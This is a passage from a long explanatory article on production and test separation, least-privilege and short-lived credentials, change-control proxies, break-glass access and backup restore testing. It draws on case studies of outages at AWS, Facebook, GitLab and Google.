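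The last breach is easy to cause by accident because many automated tests begin by emptying the database, so that each run starts from the same state. If someone pastes the production password into such a test script, it will empty the production database. A firewall between the two networks would block the connection even with the right password, so a company with both separate passwords and a firewall has to make two errors before it loses data this way. Czapiński and Wolafka list tests accidentally run against production among the human mistakes behind many outages.

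Live data in a test system is also a legal problem. Out-Law, a legal news service, pointed out that many companies did not realise British data protection law applied to customer data used in tests as well as to data in daily use. Test material can also cause problems in production. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, an account created to test a live payment service could become a tool for money laundering because it may be exempt from the usual checks.

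### What the standards required

The written rule goes back at least to BSI's *Information security management* (1995), a British code of practice better known as BS 7799. Kwok and Longley (1997), in *Code of Practice*, list "separation of operational and development environments" among its recommendations, next to segregation of duties. The code collected the advice of security professionals, not the results of any trial. Kwok and Longley thought its existence was its most significant feature, because a security manager could now warn reluctant bosses that their company didn't meet a national standard.

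The international version of 2000, *Information technology — Code of practice for information security management*, had a clause on separating "development and operational facilities". The final draft of the next edition, by ISO/IEC (2005), added test systems to the clause and gave the purpose as "to reduce the risks of unauthorised access or changes to the operational system". Its guidance covers most of the layers:

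- Development and production software should run on different systems or processors, and in different domains or directories.
- Compilers, editors and other development tools should not be accessible from production systems when nobody needs them there.
- People should use different user profiles for test and production, and menus should show which system they are in.
- Nobody should copy sensitive data into the test system.

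The draft gives several reasons for the separation. Testing can accidentally change files or crash a system, and testers need a stable environment to get meaningful results. Developers with access to production could also introduce untested code or alter data, sometimes to commit fraud. The menu labels are meant to prevent honest mistakes. They might have helped a GitLab engineer who deleted data on the wrong server in 2017, although both servers were in production.

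The payment-card industry's first standard, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), required companies to "develop and maintain secure systems and applications". The card standard's separation rule appears under that heading. Version 3.2.1, reproduced by Cloudaware, requires companies to "separate development/test environments from production environments, and enforce the separation with access controls". They must also separate the duties of the people who work in each, and may not use real card numbers in tests. Version 4.0, reproduced by WithPCI, gives the reason that test environments change constantly and so are "often less secure than the production environment". That reason concerns thieves who break in through a neglected test system, whereas the ISO draft is mostly about what developers might do.

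Governments adopted similar rules. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, a standard for U.S. state agencies in Georgia, requires different passwords for production and test. It bars developers from production or allows them access only for troubleshooting, with all activity recorded and monitored. The New Zealand government's security manual, from its intelligence agency GCSB, recommends at least three environments, partly to limit the spread of malicious code.

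### When developers began to run their own services

These rules suited a company where one department wrote software and another ran it. In *RE: Procedural Issues*, a post to a security mailing list, Vic N (2007) argued that operations staff should move code into production. A developer who did it could make undetected changes, create an opening for fraud, or disrupt the business with code nobody else had tested.

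By then Amazon was doing the opposite. The team that built each of the hundreds of services behind its website also operated it. In *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (Gray, 2006), Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, said that programmers traditionally threw their software over the wall between development and operations and forgot about it. At Amazon, he said, "You build it, you run it." In a comment quoted in intertwingly's *Collapsing the Stack* (2006), he added that Amazon had no separate operations department.

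New developers often found this surprising. In an AWS News Blog post about the interview, Barr writes that on a developer's first day at Amazon, the manager may hand over a pager and a link to the on-call schedule. A developer paged at night has to inspect the failing service and probably change something, which requires the access that the standards told companies to withhold.

The person who wrote a program usually knows best why it is failing, and being woken by its faults gives them a strong reason to remove the cause. Barr calls this coding yourself "into a good night's sleep". Vogels said that having developers run their own software had greatly improved the quality of Amazon's services, though he gave no figures. But a developer who can change production alone can also damage it, and Clark and Wilson's objection to a programmer who both maintains and runs the payment procedure applies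 to Amazon as much as to a bank.

The conflict was more about people than machines, since a team can run its own service and still test on separate computers. Amazon's design also reduced the danger somewhat, because no team could reach another service's database directly. A developer working on sales rankings therefore should not have been able to damage payment records by mistake.

### Automated deployment, staged release and separate accounts

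Three changes let developers keep responsibility for a service with less direct access to it.

The most important change was automated deployment. A developer submits a change, a colleague reviews it, and a program tests it and copies it to the production servers using the program's own credential. The developer never logs in to those servers to release it. At Knight Capital, such a program could have updated all eight servers and compared the results.

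Automated deployment moves a dangerous credential from many people to one program, so the program must restrict what it installs. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend that the system which starts programs in production accept only those built traceably from peer-reviewed code, with peer-reviewed settings. They add that this isn't enough, because an engineer acting alone could still stop the service or return it to an old version with a known security flaw.

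Staged release limits the damage from a bad change that passes every test. Some faults only appear in production, because a test system never matches it exactly. Vogels asked whether Amazon was supposed to build a second Amazon with as many machines, data centres and customers, and admitted that he had no simple answer. Amazon instead introduced new services to customers slowly and measured what happened. He was talking about whether customers liked a feature, but the same procedure limits the harm from faults. If a company with 200 servers installs a new version on two of them and it crashes, about 1% of requests fail instead of all of them. This works for faults that show up quickly, but a version that slowly corrupts records may still seem to work when the company installs it on the other 198.

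Cloud providers made it easier to separate environments. A cloud account groups a customer's machines, data and logins, and a company can open one account for production and another for tests. A login for the test account has no access to production unless an administrator grants it, so developers can have wide permissions in the test account and few in production. Permission policies can restrict their access further. But separate accounts don't restrain a tool that has permission to act on all of them, as Cloudflare found in 2025 when its complaints tool shut down the company's own storage gateway.

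### Zero Touch Production at Google

Automated deployment handles new versions of software, but operators also restart machines, remove servers and repair data. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google employees, describes a project called Zero Touch Prod, short for production, which covers every change. A change must take one of three routes:

- Automation makes the change without a person.
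- A person requests the change, and software validates it before it takes effect.
- A person uses break-glass access, which leaves a record for audit.

For the second route, Google puts safe proxies between its engineers and the systems they manage. One of them, the Tool Proxy, handles commands that engineers type. Some of these can switch off a server, and a command with the wrong target can stop several services at once. Google thought it would be too difficult and expensive to add protections to every such tool separately, so it made engineers send the commands through one program. Suppose an administrator wants to stop a job in production:

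1. She types her usual command with the proxy's name and address in front of it.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to the group of administrators.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits until someone from a group of lead administrators approves it.
4. The proxy runs the command and sends her the result.

The production servers reject administrative commands that come by any other path, except in an emergency. Waiting for approval is much like the "buddy" system Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in 1975.

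Software can also check the request itself. In Czapiński and Wolafka's account, automated systems consult a safety-check service before they change production. The service can, for example, stop several systems from rebooting a large part of the company's machines at the same time, or freeze all changes during an outage. Rate limits spread a permitted change over time, so a mistake reaches only some machines before someone notices. Schulman and Perot (2018) date Google's central safety-check service to 2009 and credit it with preventing many outages, but give no number.

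The book acknowledges that proxies take work to maintain, that people can make errors in the access policy, and that a broken proxy can lock everyone out. An attacker might also take over the proxy. To limit that risk, Google has the proxy act for the engineer who made the request, with no great privileges of its own. This avoids the confusion that ruined Tymshare's billing file, but an attacker with full control of the proxy might still be able to lie about whose request the proxy was carrying out.

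### Break-glass access

Google still needs a manual route because automation can't handle every case, especially during an incident (Beekley, 2022, *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*). The emergency route also has to work when the safeguards are broken, and Czapiński and Wolafka plan for three such failures.

| What has failed | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|
| The approval service | Ask to act alone and give a reason, which should alert security staff to review the action |
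| Something the proxy depends on | Ask the proxy's operators for an emergency mode, which might store the audit log locally |
| The proxy itself | Ask for temporary membership of a group with direct access |

If break-glass access is easier than the normal route, people will use it for ordinary work. Czapiński and Wolafka therefore suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, as well as how many people belong to groups with production access.

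### The estimate of 13%

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of its outages. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, the company set criteria for which outages the project could be expected to affect, applied them to a sample of postmortems, and extrapolated the result to all postmortems.

The book gives the figure as a percentage of all "Google-evaluated outages", while Czapiński and Wolafka's slides give it as a percentage of "all outages in scope". If only half of Google's outages were in scope, for example, 13% of those would be 6.5% of the total. The estimate also combines outages that the proxies would have prevented with outages that they would only have made milder. People at the company that built the system made these judgements in hindsight. Neither source gives the sample size or subtracts any outages that the proxies might cause.

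With those reservations, the 13% figure is plausible because it is modest, and most outages would still have happened with the system in place. Czapiński and Wolafka say the estimated savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting it.

### Amazon's mistyped command, 2017

On February 28, 2017, the team that runs S3, Amazon's file storage service, was investigating why its billing system was slow. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member following established instructions ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the team member entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

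Those servers supported two other parts of S3. One was the index, which records where every file in the region is stored, and the other allocated space for new files. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS hadn't fully restarted either of them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Customers could begin to read and delete files again at 12:26 p.m., but S3 didn't work normally until 1:54 p.m., 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the individual services on its public status page, because the tool for updating it relied on S3.

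Separating production from test would not have prevented this, because the command was meant for production. The employee was not over-privileged in the usual sense either, since removing servers was part of the job. The instructions were sound, but the employee entered a wrong value.

AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave part of the system below its minimum capacity. Suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs at least 800. An engineer can remove 20, but if she types 2,000 by mistake, or even 300, the tool blocks the command. This check requires only the subsystem's minimum, not any information about what she intended. It also runs every time, whereas a colleague asked to approve the command might easily miss an extra digit.

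The new limits are a good example of software that guards a command, although the evidence that they work is mostly their design. AWS wrote its account soon after the outage, so it could say that the change "will prevent" similar events but couldn't yet report how the tool performed. It also began checking its other tools for the same weakness.

### Facebook's failed check, 2021

When Facebook went offline on October 4, 2021, it already had a tool meant to audit commands and block harmful ones. Facebook (2021) explains that the outage began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. A command intended to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down all of its connections, and a bug prevented the tool from blocking the command.

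Another automatic precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities answer requests for its internet addresses. A facility that loses contact with the data centres stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet, because the loss usually means that its own connection is faulty. That day all the facilities lost contact at once and stopped announcing their locations, so nobody could find Facebook's servers even though they were still running.

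Engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which were hard to enter and contained equipment designed to resist changes even by someone with physical access. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices.

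It's hard to draw detailed lessons about the audit tool because outsiders don't know what the command was or why the check failed. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook said it had nothing to add to its published account. But a single check was evidently the only safeguard against a maintenance command taking down the whole backbone. AWS's repaired tool has a rate limit as well as a minimum, which would give engineers some time to react even if the minimum were wrong. Facebook doesn't say whether its command could have taken effect one region at a time. If it could have, the engineers might have seen the first region go offline and stopped.

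Facebook's emergency access also failed along with the system it was meant to repair, a situation that Google's break-glass plans are intended to cover. Facebook defended the strict security of its data centres, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. It was better prepared for the restart, when switching everything on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems and caused new crashes. Staff had practised bringing services back in drills that took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline, although they had never practised losing the whole backbone.

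## Scoped and short-lived credentials, 2010–2024

Google's proxies and AWS's repaired tool check a command when an operator runs it. A company can also limit in advance what a credential covers and how long it works. Cloud providers have offered fine control over both since about 2010, but many customers still grant far more access than anyone uses.

### Permissions for jobs instead of people

Applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege one person at a time soon becomes unmanageable. With 500 employees and 40 systems, an administrator has 20,000 combinations to consider, and some change whenever anyone joins, moves or leaves. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed assigning permissions to jobs, which they called roles, and then assigning roles to people.

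Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model has three rules. A user can act only through an active role, the role must be one the user is authorised to take, and the user can run only the transactions authorised for that role. A transaction is a program together with the data it works on, much like Clark and Wilson's approved procedures. Ferraiolo and Kuhn use a bank to show why transactions are needed. A teller entering a deposit and a supervisor correcting one read and write exactly the same files, so the bank needs a list of transactions, rather than file permissions, to distinguish the two jobs.

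Roles made staff turnover much easier to handle. A new pharmacist gets the pharmacist role, which allows dispensing drugs but not prescribing them, and loses it when they leave. The model also lets an administrator enforce separation of duties in two ways. Under a static rule, nobody who can initiate payments may hold the role that authorises them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this might be too rigid for business, so they also described a dynamic rule, under which one person may hold both roles but can't authorise a payment they initiated. According to NIST, a later version of the model became an American industry standard in 2004.

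A role grants the permissions for a whole job, which includes many different tasks. An on-call engineer's role has to let her delete a database in an emergency, so she can also delete one when she only means to read a log. An administrator can create narrower roles, but a company that makes one for every task ends up with as many roles as it once had individual permissions.

### How Amazon's cloud evaluates a request

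AWS introduced its permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), in 2010. An administrator writes policies, which are short documents listing actions and the resources they apply to, and attaches them to people, programs or roles. AWS evaluates each request by three rules:

- It denies everything by default.
- It allows a request if a policy allows it.
- If any policy explicitly denies the request, it denies it, whatever the other policies allow.

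The default denial doesn't apply to the account's root user, who has full access, as on Unix.

Suppose a company wants its nightly backup job to write to one storage bucket and delete nothing. This policy would do it:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::nightly-backups/*" },
    { "Effect": "Deny",
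      "Action": "s3:Delete*",
      "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

The version field gives the date of the policy language. The first statement allows the job to write any file in the bucket called nightly-backups. The second denies every S3 action whose name begins with "Delete", in any bucket. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a colleague later attached a second policy allowing the job to do everything in S3.

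| Request by the backup job | Allowed by a statement? | Denied by a statement? | Result | With the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write Monday's backup to nightly-backups | Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a file to another bucket | No | No | Denied | Allowed |
| Read Monday's backup | No | No | Denied | Allowed |
| Delete Monday's backup | No | Yes | Denied | Denied |

The deletion would fail even without the second statement, because nothing allows it. According to AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, the explicit denial is still useful because it holds even after another policy grants the access.

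Even with this short policy, the job could destroy Monday's backup by writing an empty file over it, because writing a file to S3 under an existing name replaces the old file. Versioning prevents this loss by keeping the old copy. If the colleague adds the second policy, the job could also set a rule that makes S3 delete old files, and the name of that action doesn't begin with "Delete". A narrow permission is therefore safer than a wide one with exceptions, because whoever writes the exceptions has to think of every way to do the same damage.

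The job's own policy may not show everything the job can do, either. A bucket can also have a policy, and AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that a request within one account succeeds if either policy allows it and neither denies it.

### Credentials that expire

The backup job also has to prove who it is. The simplest way is a permanent access key in a configuration file, which works until someone cancels it. The alternative is to let the job assume a role and receive temporary credentials:

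1. An administrator creates a role, attaches the backup policy, and lists who may assume the role.
2. The job starts on a cloud server whose identity AWS can verify, and asks to assume the role.
3. AWS issues a set of keys that expires, by default after an hour.
4. The job makes its backup with these keys. The next night it asks for new ones.

Short-lived credentials leave no permanent key in a file for a thief to find. People can work the same way, with an everyday login that only reads data and a separate role they assume when they need to change something.

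OAuth applies similar limits when one company's program needs access to a user's account at another. Before OAuth, a photo-printing website might ask for the password to the user's online album. The website could then do anything the user could, and the only way to stop it was to change the password, which also cut off every other program that had it. Under OAuth 2.0, which the internet standards document RFC 6749 defined in 2012, the printing website sends the user to the album service with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. The user logs in there, so the website never sees the password. Once the user approves the request, the service gives the website a token limited to those scopes, usually with an expiry time.

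RFC 6749 lets each service define its own scopes, and some are very broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only operations. If the user gives the assistant GitHub's older type of token with the "repo" scope, it gets about 40 operations, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. GitHub's newer tokens can be limited to reading one repository, but the user has to choose the limits.

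### What lifetime and scope each contribute

The benefit of each limit is easy to calculate for a leaked token. Suppose a company has 40 buckets, and a token ends up in a log file as soon as AWS issues it. There is a 10% chance that a thief finds it within an hour and a 90% chance that the thief finds it later that year. The expected number of buckets exposed is the chance that the token still works when the thief finds it, multiplied by the number of buckets it opens.

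| | Token opens all 40 buckets | Token opens one bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a year | 1 × 40 = 40 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Works for an hour | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

In this invented case, the shorter lifetime reduces the expected damage by a factor of 10, the narrower scope by 40, and both together by 400. Only the narrower scope limits the worst case. With the one-hour token for all 40 buckets, the company usually loses nothing but occasionally loses all of them, whereas it never loses more than one bucket with the one-year, single-bucket token.

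Two attacks on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs such as tests and releases, show that limiting a token's lifetime and limiting its permissions protect against different kinds of misuse. GitHub gives each job a token that stops working when the job ends. In March 2025, an attacker altered a popular add-on so that it printed credentials into the jobs' logs, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025, *Granite*). Any job token in those logs was useless once the job had finished, whereas API keys and private keys would have worked until their owners replaced them. In a later attack, malicious packages used the job's token while the job was still running to save stolen secrets in the victim's own repository. The token's short lifetime gave no protection, but a read-only token would have blocked the write.

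Expiry also does little against an intruder who controls the machine that requests the tokens, because the intruder can keep requesting new ones. It doesn't stop an honest mistake by someone who has just received a valid credential. It can prevent a mistake by someone who shouldn't have access at that moment, such as the one that caused AWS to lose live data at Christmas in 2012.

### The load-balancer outage of December 24, 2012

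A load balancer spreads incoming requests across a customer's servers. AWS runs load balancers for its customers and records each one's configuration, including which servers it sends requests to. According to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012), a developer accidentally ran a maintenance process against the production copy of these records at 12:24 p.m. Pacific time and deleted some of them. The developer, one of very few with access to that environment, didn't notice the mistake.

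At first the load balancers kept running, because they didn't need the missing records for ordinary work. Engineers saw only that customers could create new load balancers but not manage existing ones, which puzzled them. Whenever AWS's software tried to change a running load balancer, for example to handle more traffic, the missing records caused it to misconfigure the load balancer. The engineers found the cause while examining these cases, and at 5:02 p.m. they switched off the automatic changes. At its peak, the outage affected 6.8% of running load balancers. *Amazon Cloud Back Online After Major Christmas Outage* (Miller, 2012) lists Netflix and Heroku among the affected customers.

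The first attempt to restore the records took several hours and produced nothing usable. A second method worked at 2:45 a.m., and the team then merged in the changes made since the deletion. At 12:05 p.m. on Christmas Day, almost 24 hours after the mistake, AWS announced that the service was working normally.

AWS normally blocked all access to production data. It had made an exception for these few developers so that they could run tasks it was still automating. Each use should have required approval, but someone had made the access permanent. AWS then began requiring approval for the specific incident before any access to the production records, and said this rule would have prevented the deletion.

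That is very likely true if the developer had no reason to be in production that afternoon, since the command would have failed. AWS doesn't say what he was trying to do. If he had already had approval for other work on the same records, the wrong command would have gone through, so requiring approval for each use limits when such a mistake can happen but doesn't rule it out. AWS says the same protection had already prevented this sort of problem in its other services, but one team's permissions didn't follow the rule, and apparently nobody noticed until the data was gone.

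### Where two figures on surplus permissions come from

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show that least privilege is rare: cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both findings are real, but they measure less than they appear to.

The 1% figure comes from a Microsoft blog post (2023) summarising the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). An identity here is a person or program with a login to a cloud service, and Microsoft found ten programs for every person. It based the report on more than 500 "risk assessments" of customers' cloud accounts on AWS, Google and its own Azure. The report has no methods section and doesn't explain how Microsoft chose the organisations or over what period it measured the 1%. Microsoft also found that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions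 in 90 days, but the report doesn't say whether the 1% average includes them.

This is vendor data, and the report ends with an invitation to try Microsoft's product for finding unused permissions. Organisations that ask for a risk assessment may also have worse problems than others. Still, other vendors reported similar results. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* cites the security company Permiso, which put the share at 5.3% across all users and roles in 2022.

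An administrator can also do varied work and still use a low percentage of their permissions. Someone who holds 10,000 permissions and uses 100 of them scores 1%. Microsoft classed more than half of all identities as having access to every permission and every resource. If that is even roughly right, it is more alarming than the 1% figure, because any one of those logins could delete everything in the account. Keys also often lasted too long. Over 45% of organisations using AWS had some that they hadn't replaced for at least six months.

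*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, the files that tell GitHub Actions what to run, from 213,854 repositories. At the time, a job's token could write to the repository unless someone restricted it. The researchers searched each file for the field that sets permissions and found it in only 900, or 0.2%. They counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

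They therefore measured how many developers had left the default in place, and did not compare what each workflow could do with what it needed. Three features of the study probably push the number up:

- GitHub (2021) introduced the field in April 2021, and the researchers picked repositories by their activity up to July 2021, so developers had had little time to adopt it.
- GitHub introduced a setting for whole repositories and organisations at the same time. A workflow could be limited to reading through that setting without any sign of it in the file.
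- The researchers found repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account, so their sample favours workflows that change the repository, some of which really needed to write.

The study is still good evidence that people keep the default they are given. In February 2023 GitHub (2023) made read-only the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts, but left existing ones unchanged. Later research suggests the problem has persisted. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examined 27,863 files from Java, Python and C++ projects and found widespread gaps in permission settings.

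Moazen and colleagues classed 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories as over-privileged. This doesn't mean that the problem halved after 2022, because they studied different repositories and counted jobs instead of files. They also point out that even a careful developer can't remove some excess permissions, because GitHub sets permissions for a job and every step in the job shares them. In one of their examples, only the last of a job's three steps needs to write comments on proposed changes, but the first two can also write comments and even approve a change. Their tool, Granite, keeps the real token away from the steps and checks each request against that step's permissions. In tests on 42 over-privileged jobs, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. It made steps 7.9% slower on average.

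### Why surplus permissions stay

People notice a missing permission at once but notice an unnecessary one only after an accident. Saltzer and Schroeder used this difference to argue for denying access by default. It also encourages administrators to grant too much when users ask for access, because a user who requests one permission will probably request another next week, and granting twenty at once saves everyone time.

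Dark Reading reports that software suppliers' services also usually request every permission they might ever use, so that they don't have to ask again. Removing permissions later takes work and risks breaking something. GitHub acknowledged in 2023 that switching old workflows to read-only could break ones that "just work" with full access. Whoever narrows a permission gets blamed if a release fails the next day, but gets no credit for preventing an accident.

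### Pruning permissions from logs

Administrators can reduce surplus permissions by recording what each identity does for a while and then removing the permissions it didn't use, so they don't have to work out every need in advance. GitHub released a tool for doing this with workflows in June 2023. It runs a small proxy beside the job, records the job's requests to GitHub, and recommends the minimum permissions. A second tool combines the recommendations from several runs.

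The main danger is that a log covers only the period in which it was recorded. If a job closes the company's accounts once a year, a 90-day log that starts on a random date has about a 25% chance (90/365) of including it. In the other 75% of cases, the administrator removes a permission that the job will need. Emergency permissions are even less likely to appear, since a company may go years without restoring a database.

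The permissions a program needs can also depend on what triggers it. Moazen and colleagues describe an add-on that lists the files changed in a project. It needs permission to read proposals when someone proposes a change, but no permission when someone adds code directly. An administrator who relied only on a log of direct additions would remove a permission that the add-on needs for the next proposal. Analysing the program's code instead can produce too many permissions, including some for parts that a particular workflow never runs, and can miss others when the code is hard to interpret.

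Pruning permissions based on logs can also preserve unnecessary access. If a script has been reading customer records that it doesn't need, the log shows the permission in use, and the pruning tool keeps it.

Microsoft recommends combining pruning with extra access on request. A wrong removal then does less harm, because the user can get the permission back for a limited time. That works for a person during office hours, but a script that fails at midnight can't justify a request for more access. It is safer to run rare tasks during the recording period. A company that runs a trial restore in those weeks logs the permissions it needs and also finds out whether the restore works.

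## From having backups to proving that they restore, 2011–2024

When narrow credentials fail to prevent data loss, a company depends on its backups. Between 2011 and 2024, several companies had to rely on theirs in an emergency and published accounts of what happened. In most of these cases the backups existed, at least nominally, but the companies had trouble restoring from them.

### Why a backup needs its own storage and credentials

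Unlike a replica, a backup survives a mistaken deletion because it lags behind the live data, but restoring it loses any changes made since the copy. In an example from Google, a replica is seconds old, an export of the database to a file takes 40 minutes, and a full copy of the underlying file system takes hours. Loading a copy back probably takes as long as making it. The copies that protect against the most kinds of failure therefore tend to be the oldest and the slowest to restore.

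As the example of the six-person company showed, a backup also needs separate storage, preferably of a different kind. Google points out that a bug in the software that drives disks is unlikely to affect tape.

The same example showed why the backup needs its own login. The comparison below adds the case of a separate account. It is inferred from how each copy works and assumes that every copy was good to begin with.

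| Event | Replica | Snapshot on the same disk | Backup on other storage, same account | Backup on other storage, separate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disk fails | Survives | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| An engineer deletes customer records | Lost | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A bug in the storage software erases data | Probably lost | Probably lost | Survives if that storage runs different software | Survives if that storage runs different software |
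| Someone deletes the whole account | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survives |

### What a restore test checks

Google compares a broken backup to a light bulb that has already failed before anyone flicks the switch. A restore test is a way of flicking the switch early. It should answer several questions:

- Are the backups complete, or are they empty?
- Does the company have enough machines to restore onto?
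- Does the restore finish in an acceptable time?
- Can staff see how far it has got?
- Does it depend on something outside the company's control, such as a storage vault that closes at night?

A message that last night's backup job finished doesn't prove that the data can be restored, because the file may exist and have a plausible size but still fail to load. Google therefore trusts only tests that restore a working service from the backup. Its teams set targets for how soon data must be available again and then practise meeting them.

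Practicing restores also helps the staff who perform them. O'Reilly's *Backup and Recovery Basics* warns that staff who attempt their first big restore in production will find it more stressful and are more likely to make errors.

### Google's two recoveries from tape

In February 2011, about 0.02% of Gmail users lost their mail. *The Solution To The Gmail Glitch* (Weinberger, 2011) traces the loss to a bug in an upgrade of Google's storage software, which destroyed data even though the company kept several copies in different data centres. Google restored the mail from tape. *Google goes to the tape to get lost emails back* (Weintraub, 2011) quotes the company's explanation that tapes are safe from such bugs because they are offline.

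Google had never used its tape system for a large restore of live customer data, but staff had simulated one many times, so they could estimate how long it would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and all the accounts within several hours of it. Google still thought four days might be too long for users to wait, and later used 24 hours as a starting point for limits on such waits.

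In slides for a later talk, Google discussed an outsider's guess that the restore had needed 200,000 tapes, and called the guess unsubstantiated. A drive takes about two hours to read one tape, so reading 200,000 tapes would take 400,000 hours of drive time, or almost 17 days even with 1,000 drives.

The second case began on March 6, 2012, when a Google Music user reported that some songs no longer played. The next day an engineer found that a program meant to erase music files that users had deleted was also erasing files that nobody had deleted. The program worked in stages, and as the service grew, some stages became too slow for the next one to rely on their results. The faulty version had first run on February 6, so the damage had gone unnoticed for a month. About 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users were missing.

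The tapes held 436,223 of those tracks, in off-site storage. Recovering them went as follows:

1. Engineers split the work into 5,475 restore jobs and wrote a program to request them. Typing one request a minute would have taken more than three days.
2. The tape system listed 5,337 tapes, and trucks began bringing them to a data centre.
3. Technicians loaded the tapes by hand, which earlier drills had shown to be hundreds of times faster than using the suppliers' robots.
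4. By the morning of March 10, 74% of the files were back. The storage company had failed to send 1,862 tapes, and 17 others were bad, so the staff sent for the missing tapes and for spares.
5. By March 11 more than 99.95% of this work was finished, but an unrelated failure then occupied the team for two days. Users got the tracks back on March 13.

The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so tracks before anyone backed them up. Most came from Google's store, which still had the originals. Google recovered the rest by having the affected users' devices upload them again.

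Google had held yearly disaster drills since 2006, and the 2012 drill was only weeks earlier. The tape team had tried a new tool in that drill and then used it to find the right tapes. The estimate was less accurate this time, since the recovery took five working days instead of two. Google chose these two stories itself, and nobody knows how the recoveries would have gone without practice. But the staff used specific things from the drills, such as the tool and the method of loading tapes by hand, which is better evidence that the drills helped than a general claim of preparedness.

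### GitLab's wrong server, 2017

GitLab runs GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Its database was on a primary server, and a secondary server held a replica in case the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) begins at about 17:20 UTC, when an engineer was preparing to test a way of spreading the database's load. He copied the production database to staging by hand because he wanted fresher data than the automatic daily copy provided.

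The load on the database rose from about 19:00, apparently because of spam. A background job added to the load by trying to delete a GitLab employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. By 23:00 the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had discarded records of changes the secondary still needed. The engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy the whole database from the primary again.

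The copying program then appeared to hang. The engineers raised one limit on connections, and the database would no longer restart. They lowered another limit, which had been far too high for almost a year, and the database restarted, but the program still appeared to hang. It was silently waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal for the program, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the official manual made this clear.

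At about 23:30 the engineer who had made the copy for staging guessed that the failed attempts had left files on the secondary. He deleted the directory again, but he was logged in to the primary. He stopped the command after a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first report (2017).

The engineers then looked for a copy to restore.

| Method | What they found |
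|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon's S3 storage | An empty bucket |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks | GitLab had not switched them on for the database servers |
| The replica on the secondary | The engineers had wiped it that evening to repair it |
| Daily snapshot for loading into staging | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |

The export had failed because the database ran version 9.6 of its software and the export program was version 9.2, which stops with an error when used on a newer database. GitLab's software was supposed to select the export program version that matched the database on the same machine. But the export ran on a machine that had no database, so the software defaulted to the old version. Each failure triggered an e-mail, but the receiving mail server rejected these e-mails because they weren't properly signed.

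The copy the engineer had made six hours earlier for his test saved most of the day's data. Staging used cheap, slow disks, so moving the data back took around 18 hours. The staging database also lacked webhooks, the settings that send automatic messages to customers' other systems, because GitLab removes them there so that tests can't trigger them. The engineers had to recover them from a second copy. The site was fully back at about 18:00 on February 1.

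Customers' code was stored separately and survived. But the company permanently lost the changes made to the database after 17:20, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the copy made by chance, it would have lost nearly a full day of changes.

### Why GitLab's methods failed together

During the outage, GitLab's staff counted five backup and replication methods, none of which was working reliably, though the postmortem lists four. Either way, it looks like bad luck, because even if five methods each worked only half the time and failed independently, the chance of all five failing would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

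But the methods weren't independent. GitLab had left the disk snapshots off because it assumed that the other procedures, including the export that turned out to be broken, were enough. The engineers had wiped the replica during the same repair that led to the accident. Nobody had tested the restore procedure regularly because nobody was responsible for it, so every fault could persist.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose that half of all companies put someone in charge of backups, and there each method works 90% of the time. At the other half nobody is in charge, and each method works 10% of the time. An average method still works half the time, but the chance that all five fail is now:

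0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30%

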